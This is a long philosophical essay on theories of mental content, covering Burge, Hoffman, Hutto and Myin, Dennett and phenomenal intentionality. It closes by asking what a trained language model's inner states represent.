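Suppose a theory gave every simple perceptual state a single content, and this settled what Ann believes about the buttons. If she believes that the left button gives coffee and the right one tea, then pressing the left one suggests that she wants coffee, and the interpretation that swaps the drinks is wrong. The case of sex and babies would be easier too, because people who believe they can't conceive often still want sex.

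But Ann also expects the machine to hum and the drink to be hot. We could rule out the hum as her goal by asking whether she would press the button of a silent machine, but this method can't separate results that she thinks always come together. To explain the desires for rain tomorrow and for immortality, we would still need an account of how concepts combine, and of where the concept of tomorrow comes from, since nobody can perceive tomorrow.

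Perceptual contents also would not explain why Ann's desire is frustrated if the machine is empty. From a complete account of what she sees and believes, we could learn that no coffee came out, but not that her desire was for coffee. Whyte would add that coffee would have ended the desire and reinforced pressing the button. Papineau would add that the desire has not produced what it, or the concepts in it, were selected to produce.

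## Whether biological success can amount to correctness

Function-based theories explain truth and falsity in terms of what helped a creature's ancestors. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argues that this can't work, because there is a "root mismatch" between representational success and biological success. A perception succeeds as a representation if it is accurate, while a trait succeeds biologically if its effects help the animal survive and reproduce. Accuracy is a relation between a state and the world, and it helps the animal only when the state affects what the animal does.

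Burge accepts that accurate perception is usually useful. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also accepts that perceptual systems evolved by natural selection and that an animal's needs help to determine what it perceives. But he thinks that when an accurate perception is useful, its accuracy isn't what makes it useful. On his view, a predator detector's function is to start an escape, not to detect predators.

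### The argument and the heart

Graham reconstructs the core of the argument in three steps. Applied to perception, and with its consequence for theories of content added as a fourth step, it goes like this:

1. Representing accurately does not in itself further fitness.
2. A capacity is a biological function of a trait only if it furthers fitness in itself.
3. So representing accurately is not a biological function of perceptual states.
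4. So a theory that treats misrepresentation as a failure of biological function is false.

Graham accepts the first step and rejects the second. Pumping fluid doesn't in itself further fitness either. It helps an animal only because the fluid carries oxygen to the muscles the animal uses to find food and escape predators. If the second step were right, pumping wouldn't be a function of the heart, and the only biological functions would be activities like feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing. A polar bear's white fur is an even closer comparison, because matching the snow, like accuracy, is a relation between the animal and its surroundings. The fur's function is to match the snow, even though this helps the bear only by hiding it from its prey.

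Burge also describes a rabbit-like animal that often runs from predators that aren't there. Running makes it stronger and more agile, so it escapes more easily when a predator does come. Burge says the animal's predator detector misrepresents on these occasions without failing in any biological function. Graham replies that the detector may have two functions, providing exercise and representing danger, and that a false alarm fulfils only the first. Similarly, if producing sperm also kept the testes healthy, a sperm that never reached an egg would still have failed to do what sperm are for.

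A function-based theory of content needs a stronger claim than this reply provides. Graham claims only that accuracy is in fact one of the functions of perception. He is willing to grant Burge that accuracy might not consist in fulfilling a function, and he imagines an animal whose perceptions have no function. Its species has stopped moving, has no predators and feeds like a plant, so it never uses what it sees. If its perceptions can still be accurate or inaccurate, accuracy must be something other than biological success. A defender of teleosemantics would have to say that the animal's states no longer represent anything, which is a milder version of what Millikan says about Swampman.

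### Functions that concern causes

Vicente reads the argument differently in *Burge on representation and biological function*. If functions are selected effects, accuracy can't be a function, because it concerns how the state fits what caused it and is not an effect of the state.

Vicente answers with the kind of account Dretske gave of the jay. If selection favours a state because it makes an animal run when something nearby changes suddenly, the state gains two functions, causing running and indicating sudden changes. Either function can fail while the other succeeds, so representing accurately can still be a biological function even if a false alarm is useful.

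Burge could reply that only the running did the animal any good. But the running helped because it tended to happen when there was danger; running at random moments wouldn't have helped. So to explain why the state spread, we have to mention what it indicated as well as what it caused.

Vicente accepts that, on his reply, some biological functions would not be selected effects, so the usual definition would need revising. Neander similarly says that a visual system can have the function of responding to something. Vicente also argues that Burge can't easily avoid the same problem. Burge accepts that function and covariation fully explain simple sensing, such as a bacterium's sensitivity to light, and says only that perception requires more. But indicating light, like accuracy, doesn't in itself further fitness, so if the mismatch argument worked, it would also count against Burge's own account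 of sensing.

### An alarm that is usually false

An example with invented figures shows how far usefulness and accuracy can come apart. An animal hears a rustle in the grass. Staying put when there is a predator costs it 100 units of fitness, and running from nothing costs it 1. Assume for simplicity that running from a real predator always works and costs nothing. If the probability of a predator is p, running costs 1 − p on average and staying costs 100p. Running is therefore the better choice when

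1 − p < 100p, which means p > 1/101,

or slightly less than 1%.

Suppose that the alarm goes off whenever the probability reaches 2%, and that exactly 2 in every 100 rustles come from predators. The table compares three policies. Running counts as judging that there is a predator, and staying counts as judging that there isn't.

| Policy over 100 rustles | Times right about the predator | Total cost |
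|---|---|---|
| Always run | 2 | 98 |
| Never run | 98 | 200 |
| Run only from predators | 100 | 0 |

An animal that runs at all 100 alarms when only 2 involve a predator is wrong 98 times, but selection favours it over one that never runs and is right 98 times. Burge is right to reject a theory on which a state is correct whenever acting on it is a good policy, because that theory would call all 100 alarms correct, including the 98 with no predator.

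The last row shows why accuracy can still matter to selection. An animal that could tell predators from the wind would do better than either of the others. Graham adds that an unreliable alarm is worth having only because it rarely misses a real predator. He thinks most perception is not like this, and compares it to the heart, which has to pump all the time, rather than to sperm, which need to succeed only occasionally.

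A consumer theory like Millikan's gives a better answer than the crude theory, because it distinguishes the success of a policy from success on a particular occasion. Running at every rustle was a good policy only because 2 rustles in 100 came from predators. Such escape systems exist now because they got animals away from predators, which they could do only when a predator was there. The alarm therefore represents a predator, and the other 98 alarms are false even though nothing in the animal is broken. Papineau's example of vervet monkeys, which mostly give their eagle alarm at clouds and aeroplanes, is similar.

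Burge's exercise example makes this harder, because the false alarms in it also did some good. A consumer theorist could answer that exercise helps the animal whatever made the rustle, so this benefit doesn't require the alarm to match anything in the world and adds nothing to its content. The theorist would then have to say that a state's content depends on whichever benefit does require a match with the world, even if that benefit is a small part of why the alarm spread.

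The answer also assumes that the content is *predator*. If the alarm instead means there is at least a 1% chance of a predator, all 100 alarms are correct. Vicente raises a related doubt about Burge's example, since the animal might represent only a sound or a sudden change. But he doesn't think choosing a different content removes the mismatch. Whatever the alarm represents, the animal could sometimes benefit from an alarm when that thing is absent.

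### Simulating the evolution of perception

Graham takes it as established that accurate perception helped our ancestors. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues deny this. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a file's icon is useful partly because it hides the computer's inner workings. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) tested the idea with "interface games", in which strategies for perceiving the world compete in an evolving population, and found that accurate strategies do badly when gathering information takes a lot of time or energy.

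Hoffman's group also used genetic algorithms, which Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, describe step by step:

1. The programmer creates a world of resources with different payoffs, and a population of agents. Each agent starts with a random rule for which resources produce which percepts.
2. The agents choose resources using only their percepts, and the program adds up their payoffs.
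3. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. Each new agent combines the rules of two parents, with occasional mutations.
4. The program repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations.

Accurate rules effectively died out in these simulations, and the rules that took over grouped resources by payoff rather than by their real properties. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) adds a mathematical proof that a strategy that maximises expected payoff does better than one that first estimates the true state of the world.

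Berke and colleagues explain the result with a frog whose eggs hatch best in moderately salty pools. They then give the frog a second goal, finding the fly larvae that live in fresher water. In the version below, all the figures are invented and the frog has only two percepts.

| Pool | Eggs that hatch | Larvae found | If tuned to eggs | If tuned to salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1 | 9 | Bad | Low |
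| Slightly salty | 9 | 6 | Good | Low |
| Salty | 9 | 3 | Good | High |
| Very salty | 1 | 0 | Bad | High |

If a frog uses pools only to lay eggs, its percepts should be tuned to how many eggs will hatch. A frog with such percepts will always choose a pool where 9 eggs hatch if there is one, while a frog that perceives salt will average 5 whether it chooses a saltier or a less salty pool. This advantage depends on the most eggs hatching at intermediate salt levels. If more salt were always better, percepts tuned to hatching would track salt too.

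When the first frog gets hungry, its percepts don't help it find food, because it finds an average of 4.5 larvae in both "good" and "bad" pools. The frog that perceives salt finds an average of 7.5 in "low" pools and 1.5 in "high" ones. To do well at both tasks with one set of percepts, a frog has to tell all four kinds of pool apart.

Berke and colleagues argue that real animals are in this position. A person may want a stick for a fire at one moment and for self-defence at the next, but the stick doesn't start to look different when the goal changes. Perception is similarly inflexible when two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. Tuning perception to the average payoff over all goals wouldn't help, because the payoff that matters to the animal is the one for its current goal. In their simulations, the difference between accurate percepts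 and percepts tuned to payoff gradually disappeared as they increased the number of independent goals.

Dalla Riva, in the preprint *Between Interface and Truth*, gives a mathematical treatment that covers both results. For two states of the world, a and b, he defines a distance:

σ²(a, b) = the average, over all the animal's tasks, of (payoff in a − payoff in b)².

Giving two states the same percept makes the animal worse at estimating payoffs exactly when this distance is greater than zero. For the fresh and very salty pools, the distance is 0 if laying eggs is the only task. If finding food is equally important, the distance is (0 + 81)/2 = 40.5. The best percepts therefore keep every distinction that matters to some task and can drop the rest. If the four kinds of pool are equally common and the frog has only three percepts, it should merge slightly salty with salty, the pair with the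 smallest distance.

The proof assumes that percepts stay the same from task to task. If they could change with the animal's goals, each task could have its own percepts, and Hoffman's result would apply again. Even with fixed percepts, the animal perceives only the differences that have mattered to creatures like it. Dalla Riva also cites an objection by Anderson that applies even when the animal has a single goal. An animal that perceives a pool only as "bad" can't tell whether to look for saltier or fresher water.

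Neither side's simulations establish what makes a percept accurate. In these models, a percept counts as accurate if it follows the real quantity, such as the amount of salt. But if the egg-tuned percept means *good for eggs*, it is accurate every time. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen made this kind of objection. In Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman lists Cohen's complaints, including that Hoffman's group in effect argues for accurate perception of payoffs, and that we must know what percepts represent before we can call them true or false. Hoffman says his group answered them in 2015. The complaint about what percepts represent matters most for Burge's question, because the simulations can show which distinctions selection preserves, but not why a percept that preserves them is correct or incorrect.

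### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* that no theory of this kind has explained how mental states have content, which they call the Hard Problem of Content. Covariation lets us predict when a state will occur, but it doesn't establish what the state represents, or even that it represents anything. Smoke, for example, covaries with fire but doesn't represent that there is a fire.

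They think adding functions doesn't help. Selection can give a frog's state the function of guiding the frog's response to flies. But it doesn't follow that the state has the function of representing how things are, so nothing in the history of selection makes the state true or false. Following Fodor, they add that this history can't settle under which description the frog represents flies. They conclude that simple minds are directed at things without representing them, and that content arises only with language and social practices.

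This leaves them with a problem about illusions. Roberts, in his review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, finds much of their criticism convincing but points out that if perception has no correctness conditions, it is hard to say how an illusion differs from seeing things properly. He also thinks they should have discussed Fodor's asymmetric dependence, which adds conditions to covariation to make error possible.

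Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, agrees that covariation isn't content, because covariation runs both ways, whereas a dog doesn't represent a thought about it. He thinks defenders of functions already knew this, and that Dretske solved the problem in the 1980s. On Dretske's definition, a gauge's needle at E means that the tank is empty if the gauge has the function of indicating the state of the tank, and does this partly by pointing to E when the tank is empty. The reading therefore attributes a property, being empty, to a particular thing, the tank, and this attribution can be false. If the needle sticks at E while the tank is full, it no longer indicates that the tank is empty, but it still has the function of doing so.

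Hutto and Myin could reply that "the function of indicating" is what they dispute. They would say that the frog's state has only the function of guiding a snap. Burge and Vicente argue about the difference between these two functions, so Dretske's definition can't settle the matter without an argument like Vicente's.

Miłkowski also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. They accept that sentences can be true or false, yet nobody has a complete theory of what makes the sentences of a natural language true. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages and said that his method wouldn't work for natural ones. We can still give truth conditions for simple sentences, just as we can give accuracy conditions for simple perceptions. Miłkowski argues that the missing theory is no more a reason to deny that perceptions have content than to deny that sentences do. Denying both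 would mean that no theory is true, including the theory that makes the denial. The argument is fair, but it defends only the assumption that perceptions have content and doesn't support any particular explanation of that content. Hutto and Myin also think that social practices supply what simple minds lack, though Roberts complains that they say too little about how.

### Signals that map onto the world

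Mann and Pain defend Millikan's theory against the objection. They say Hutto and Myin treat every function-based theory as covariation with a function added. This is a reasonable description of Dretske's and Neander's theories, but not of Millikan's. In Millikan's theory, the consumer's response determines what a signal has to match. For example, a honeybee's dance is true if there is food where it sends the other bees and false if there isn't, regardless of what dances usually covary with.

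Fires don't make smoke in order to guide a consumer, so smoke can't be false, although someone can misread it. A signal can also be true by accident, as when a nerve cell in a frog's eye misfires just as a fly passes and the frog catches the fly. Conversely, the animal in the rustling grass example produced false alarms while working properly. So on Millikan's theory, a signal's truth doesn't depend on whether its producer was working properly. The theory can accept this part of Burge's mismatch because it uses past successes to determine what a signal has to match, not whether it matches now.

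Some critics still deny that this is truth. Michael Rescorla accepts that such a signal can fail, but doesn't accept that failing in this way makes it false. Mann and Pain reply that neither he nor Burge says what else truth requires. They suspect that the dispute with Hutto and Myin might be partly verbal. Both sides agree that the frog's visual system evolved to guide its tongue and that its signals can fail to match what is there, but disagree about whether to call such a signal false.

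Hutto and Myin do state one further requirement clearly, which is intensionality. Mann and Pain say a theory of content needn't meet it. Millikan explains how someone can think of the same man twice without realising it, without appealing to different ways of presenting him. This may be enough to defend the claim that a frog's signal has a truth condition. To cover people as well, a defender needs Millikan's explanation to work for the person who knew that Eisenhower was in command but not that Truman's successor was.

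### Whether a false belief breaks a rule

If functions do give a frog's state a condition that it can fail to meet, that condition is a descriptive norm, like the one that makes a damaged pineal gland defective. Kripke thought meaning needed more than this, since what a person means by "plus" determines how she *ought* to answer. But Burge doesn't object to norms without an "ought". According to Vicente, Burge regards the standard of accuracy as a natural norm, one that applies whether or not anyone accepts it. Burge and Millikan agree that a frog could be subject to such a standard, but disagree about where it comes from.

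The philosopher John Haugeland thought that biological norms were too weak to account for objective truth. He imagined a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. A certain pattern of red and green stripes also sets off the birds' yellow detector, although butterflies with these stripes are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argued that we can't say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, since every normal bird reacts this way. Biological norms only let us judge a bird against the rest of its species, so we can't use them to show that the whole species is wrong.

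Millikan's rule seems to allow a different answer. Avoiding butterflies helped the birds only when the butterflies were poisonous, so the state represents poison, and every bird that rejects a striped butterfly is mistaken. A whole species can then be wrong about poison, but still not about whether the stripes are yellow. Haugeland thought real objectivity requires a commitment to treating things as having stable properties that can be checked in other ways, such as by measuring colour with an instrument. Mann and Pain reply that such a commitment might depend on functions, perhaps ones acquired through learning or culture. Haugeland doesn't rule this out, but nobody has shown that it is true.

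Sellars held instead that having a concept requires taking part in a practice of giving reasons. Salis (2022) argues in *The given and the hard problem of content* that in the 1950s Sellars anticipated Hutto and Myin's point about covariation. Iron rusts in some places and not in others, so in a sense it sorts them. A parrot might squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red. But neither knows what follows from something being red, so for Sellars neither has the concept. He thought that analysing knowledge without mentioning the norms of giving reasons was the same kind of mistake as defining moral goodness in purely natural terms.

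Some ordinary cases suggest that whether a belief is true is separate from whether someone ought to hold it. Suppose a woman sees a reflection in a window and concludes that the hall light is on. The hall is dark, so her belief is false, but she believed what her evidence supported. A man who decides by tossing a coin that the light is on may be right, but he ought not to have believed it. If correctness just means truth, explaining whether either belief is correct doesn't require an "ought", and a descriptive norm might be enough.

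But if the woman walks into the dark hall and still believes that the light is on, we can criticise her in a way that we can't criticise a gland or a frog. A defender of descriptive norms can say that the demand that she respond to evidence applies to her because she can recognise and weigh it, and that this demand is separate from her belief's truth condition. Sellars would say that she couldn't have a belief about the hall unless she were already answerable to reasons. If he is right, a theory of functions could explain how a frog's signal goes wrong without explaining what makes the woman's state a belief.

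## Weighing the alternatives to reduction

Sellars, Burge, and Hutto and Myin doubt that covariation and function can explain what makes a belief true or false, but none of them denies that people have beliefs. Anyone who shares their doubts needs another view of what beliefs are. Some philosophers try to explain belief through the way we predict one another's behaviour, and others through conscious experience. Burge thinks psychology can use the idea of representation without defining it in other terms, while Hutto and Myin restrict content to creatures with language.

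### Predicting behaviour from the intentional stance

If someone throws a brick at Ella, she will probably duck. We can easily predict this by assuming that she sees the brick and doesn't want it to hit her. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We could instead take the design stance and assume that a thing will do what it is for, or take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics. Nobody could predict Ella's reaction from the physical stance, because they would have to trace every photon from the brick to her eye and every signal from her eye to her muscles.

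Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by ascribing them. Davidson similarly held that we find out what a person believes by interpreting her behaviour. Such views can easily allow for mental states about absent objects. Ascribing to Suzy a desire to meet Elvis helps us predict her trip to Graceland, whether or not he exists.

A useful fiction might also predict well, so Dennett needs a reason to call beliefs real. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives one using a picture made of 900 dots. Each row repeats ten black dots and ten white ones, except where random noise has changed a dot. Suppose that nine dots are wrong and that it takes 50 bits to describe the stripes (both figures are invented):

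1. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits.
2. Picking out one dot from 900 takes 10 bits, so listing the nine exceptions takes 90.
3. Describing the stripes and the exceptions therefore takes 140 bits.

On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one has thought of that description. For example, black and white dots might form stripes. If noise has changed half the dots at random, describing the stripes no longer makes the description shorter than listing every dot.

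Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. In principle, a vast arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over many thousands of steps, or by working out which move is best. The second method is riskier because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* describes Dennett's similar reply to Robert Nozick, that an alien that could calculate every physical cause would still miss something real if it never took the intentional stance.

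The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes that Dennett sometimes takes the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. His test gives us a reason not to take that very seriously, because a short description of the switch predicts just as much, as with Bennett's thermostat.

### Whether goals depend on the interpreter

Critics usually object that Dennett makes a creature's goals depend on someone else's mind. His test for real patterns partly answers this objection, since a shorter description of the data can exist even if nobody uses it. But the same data may contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret Ella differently. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will take her own life. Both predict well over the long run, and each treats his own failures as noise.

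Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which represent the same facts with different numbers. Dennett thinks this understates the problem, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. He holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs, and that the observer then chooses the pattern. If so, what Ella wants can also depend on the observer.

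The same problem affects error. Two observers might agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are mistakes, and Dennett says there is no fact about which of them is right. On this view, there may also be no fact about whether the woman who writes 115 for 68 + 57 has added badly or correctly followed a different rule.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is real, a short computer program should be able to produce the interpretation. This would rule out an interpretation that needs a long list of special cases, but two interpretations might still be equally simple.

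Dennett answers the worry that content explains nothing with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning matters more than its colour or lettering. To predict who will come in, we need to know what it leads people to believe. Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain that cause behaviour, but Dennett replies that many small processes could produce the same pattern of behaviour without a separate structure for each belief.

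### Content from conscious experience

A ripe tomato looks red to Ella whether or not anyone interprets her. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that all original intentionality comes from such experiences. "Phenomenal" refers to what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Horgan and Tienson argue for the view partly by asking readers to attend to their own experience.

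Angela Mendelovici also argues that the theories in the earlier chapters give some experiences the wrong content. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, call them tracking theories, because they derive content from what a state detects, carries information about or otherwise corresponds to. Their main example is colour:

1. When Ella sees the tomato as red, her experience represents a simple, vivid, warm quality.
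2. The best candidate for what her experience tracks is something like a disposition to reflect light with a wavelength of about 650 nanometres.
3. The disposition has to do with wavelengths, and the quality does not.
4. Properties that differ in this way are different properties.
5. So her experience represents something other than what it tracks.

Other facts about colour, and facts about taste, seem to support this. Mendelovici and Bourget point out in *Naturalizing intentionality* that purple looks like a mixture of two colours and blue does not, though nothing in the way surfaces reflect light corresponds to this difference. The sweetener aspartame tastes very different from some molecules that are chemically almost the same, while many unrelated chemicals taste bitter.

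A tracking theorist could reply that experience presents the reflecting property in a special way, just as someone can think of H₂O as water. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that the way of presenting it would then alone explain the content we are familiar with. A critic might instead reject the first step, because introspection may reveal only what an experience is like, not what it represents. Papineau agrees with Mendelovici that sensory experience is purely qualitative, but finds that her positive view seems to dissolve when he tries to make it precise. Mendelovici, in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, insists that experiences still essentially represent in an important sense.

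If experience doesn't represent wavelengths, it may represent what David Chalmers calls Edenic colours. In *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, he suggests that perception presents a world of perfect colours, though perhaps no such world has ever existed. A function-based theory has trouble allowing experience to represent such colours, because selection can't favour a response to a property that nothing has ever had. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can allow it by saying that colour experience is always mistaken.

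One problem with this is that if nothing has Edenic colours, Ella is wrong when a ripe tomato looks red to her and equally wrong when a lime does. The theory needs a second standard to explain why seeing the lime as red is the worse mistake. *Phenomenal Intentionality and Color Experience* makes the related objection that some versions of the view count colour experiences as inaccurate when they should not.

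### The objection from unconscious states

Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that monkeys like bananas. Psychologists also attribute content to the early stages of vision and to our unspoken knowledge of grammar, neither of which seems to feel like anything. In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Gualtiero Piccinini therefore thinks that phenomenal intentionality can't work as a general theory.

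Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it, and that this content derives from the interpreter's own conscious states. This accounts for the content of many unconscious states, but it makes that content depend on interpretation, and critics of Dennett objected to much the same feature of his account.

Mendelovici and Bourget prefer to deny that unconscious states have intentionality. On their view, the sleeper is merely disposed to have certain conscious thoughts. They think even conscious thoughts contain less than we suppose. For example, a philosopher may say that mental properties "supervene" on physical ones with only the gist in mind, and give an exact definition when a colleague asks for one. She was disposed to ascribe this definition to her thought, but it was not part of the thought's intentional content.

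Mendelovici also replied to Piccinini that explaining the representations of brain science is one of the "easy" problems of aboutness. The hard one, on her view, is explaining the aboutness we notice in our own thoughts and perceptions. Both research programmes can continue under this division, but her theory then explains little about the frog, or about Suzy's desire while she sleeps on the bus.

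Basing content on consciousness can also look like replacing one mystery with another. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that if consciousness is physical, their theory fits a physical picture of the world, and if it isn't, nobody should demand that every theory fit that picture. This is a good reply to someone who objects to consciousness on principle, but it doesn't explain why an experience with a reddish feel is about redness.

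### Representation as a basic kind

When a friend walks towards us, her image on the retina doubles in size each time her distance halves, but she doesn't seem to grow. Psychologists explain this by supposing that the visual system represents her size and allows for her distance. Burge thinks the success of such explanations is enough to justify the idea of representation. His view, which we can call primitivism, is that representation is a real kind that psychology may use without reducing it to anything else.

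Fodor gave the best-known argument against treating representation as primitive. He expected that a complete list of the basic properties of physics would include charge but not aboutness. In a passage that Mendelovici and Bourget quote, he concluded, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." But hearts and inflation will not be on the list either. They depend on physical facts, and doctors and economists can study them without defining them in terms of physics. A primitivist can likewise accept that representation depends on physical facts but deny that psychology must define it.

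Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, separates the question of what content explains from how to reduce it. He follows Burge in holding that some psychological explanations need content and others don't, and recommends leaving content out wherever nothing is lost. He then argues that many early perceptual processes can be explained as computations without content, which challenges Burge's heavy reliance on perception. Knoll thinks content is needed when anything a person knows might change the conclusion. For example, someone working out whether the hall light is on might consider a power cut or a neighbour's remark.

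Primitivism can therefore help explain why the friend doesn't seem to grow, but not why her image leads to a representation in a person and, presumably, not in a puddle. The history of genetics suggests that waiting for an explanation can be reasonable, because biologists used the idea of a gene successfully for decades before they found out what genes were made of. But primitivists who expect a similar discovery have postponed the question, and the rest must accept that some physical systems represent and others don't, with no general account of the difference.

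### Minds without content, and the return of the problem

Raleigh's *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science* explains that, for Hutto and Myin, selection accounts for why a frog is directed at flies, but content requires public symbols and social norms. Explanations that don't use inner representations support their view. For example, Rodney Brooks built robots without inner symbols, and Tim van Gelder used differential equations to explain how the governor on a steam engine works.

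If the frog's state has no content, a frog that snaps at a pellet fails to get food but makes no false judgement, and we don't have to decide whether its state means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". The view has more trouble explaining the resting rat, whose brain cells fire in sequences that match routes it isn't on. In a post about Hutto and Myin's 2013 book, Piccinini adds that some animals store food in thousands of places and find it again, and that our only explanation of such abilities involves representations. Hutto replied that he expects explanations without content to eventually cover much more of cognition.

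Piccinini also objects that their argument proves too much. If natural facts can't give content to a frog's state, it is hard to see how they could give content to a sentence. According to Raleigh, their answer appeals to people's tendencies to copy one another, conform, and teach and enforce norms.

A child says "bird" when an aeroplane passes, and an adult frowns. If the adult frowns because she thinks the child is wrong, she already has a thought with content. If she is simply disposed to frown, the community's use of "bird" is a product of dispositions and past rewards, and the earlier questions arise again. The community's past corrections may not settle whether "bird" applies to an aeroplane that nobody could have told from a bird. If nobody has added numbers above a certain size, the community's past sums fit "quus" as well as "plus". And if correct use is whatever the community enforces,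 people weren't mistaken when they all called whales fish.

Speakers of a language, unlike frogs, can challenge a correction and give reasons. But Hutto and Myin would have to show how people came to do this without already having thoughts that were true or false. Raleigh mentions Korbak's argument that their way of separating minds with content from minds without it would count even simple biological signals as symbols, which would leave no minds without content. Raleigh adds that content from social norms could still extend to parts of the brain. A calculator's symbols get their meaning from our practice of arithmetic, but it is still useful to say that one of its parts carries the 1.

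### Evidence for each view and room for partial reduction

The table applies the six tests to each view.

| Test | Interpretivism | Phenomenal intentionality | Primitivism | Minds without content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Yes, but observers may disagree about which cases are errors | Yes, but perhaps too much of it | Takes it as given | Only for language users |
| Determinacy | Not always | Clearer for experience than for thought | As much as psychology needs | Unnecessary for frogs, unexplained for speakers |
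| Absence | Yes | Yes | Takes it as given | Only for language users |
| Independence from minds | Not if the observer chooses the pattern | Only if consciousness doesn't presuppose aboutness | Doesn't attempt it | Only if norms can arise without contentful thoughts |
| Correctness | Depends on the interpretation | The world is as it seems | Accuracy is a natural norm | Comes from social norms |
| Explanation | Content helps predict action | Unclear for unconscious guidance | Its main strength | Content does nothing in simple animals |

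Interpretivism would become more plausible if ascribing beliefs continued to predict behaviour but neuroscientists found no structures that matched individual beliefs. Finding structures that showed whether Brown or Jones was right about Ella would count against Dennett's claim of indeterminacy. An interpretivist can accept a partial reduction by letting biological function limit the acceptable interpretations, although Dennett thinks we interpret functions too.

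More cases in which experience seems to present something other than what it tracks would support phenomenal intentionality. Evidence that unconscious states guide reasoning as flexibly as conscious ones would weaken the case that it covers the whole mind. But Mendelovici and Bourget define intentionality by pointing to conscious thoughts and visual experiences, so they could deny that the unconscious states are intentional. They accept that tracking and function explain the representations of brain science. They also note that consciousness itself might turn out to be a kind of tracking, as it is on a view Kriegel defends. That would make a full reduction possible, but its defenders would have to answer the argument from colour.

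Primitivism gains support whenever removing content makes a psychological explanation worse, and loses it whenever an explanation without content does equally well. A successful reduction would refute the claim that content can't be reduced, but not the claim that psychologists were entitled to use the concept before anyone had reduced it. Burge accepts that function and covariation explain simple sensing, so his view allows a reduction that covers simple sensing but not perception.

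Hutto and Myin need to explain abilities like the rat's route planning and the recovery of stored food without appealing to content. They also need to explain how social norms began without assuming contentful thoughts. They already use selection to explain what simple minds are directed at, so they accept a reduction of directedness but not of truth and falsity.

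## Saying what the states of a trained network represent

The developers of a language model know which text it learned from and how they measured its success, whereas biologists have to reconstruct how frogs evolved to catch flies. Researchers can also read and change any value inside the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that the only limit on such experiments is the computation they require. So someone who derives content from covariation, structure, causal role or function should have all the facts needed to say what a language model's inner states represent, if they represent anything.

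### How training changes the weights

A neural network consists of layers of units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the output. The values in a layer at a given moment form an activation vector, and these vectors are the inner states whose content is in dispute. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

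The first stage of training, called pre-training, repeats one small procedure over as much as trillions of words. Suppose that the text contains the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". (The figures are invented.)

1. The network receives "The capital of Poland is" and gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.20.
2. The algorithm calculates the loss, a measure of error. Here it is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. It would be 0 if the probability had been 1.
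3. For each weight, the algorithm works out how a small change would affect the loss. Suppose one weight is 0.50, and raising it lowers the loss at a rate of 0.4 per unit.
4. The algorithm moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, this weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, to 0.54.
5. That change alone raises the probability of "Warsaw" to about 0.203.

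Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the result a base model, which continues text plausibly but can't reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, first on examples of good answers and then on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the one they prefer more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict people's preferences, and its ratings serve as the reward.

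### Training as a source of functions

The training algorithm tends to keep weights that help lower the loss and changes those that raise it. An inner state that helps the network predict "Warsaw" therefore persists partly because of what it did in the past. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, follow Shea in counting this as selection through learning, and conclude that this selection gives inner states functions.

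Training alters a single network rather than choosing among many competing ones, so Dretske's jay is a closer comparison than the evolution of hearts. The network's history still matters more than its present wiring. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an untrained network whose random weights happened to match a trained model's, a kind of artificial Swampman, would represent nothing.

But pre-training rewards only predicting text. A state selected for predicting text may have the function of tracking which words follow which, and its content would then be a fact about words rather than about Warsaw.

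### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every entry leads only to more Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask a version of this question about activation vectors, which they call the vector grounding problem.

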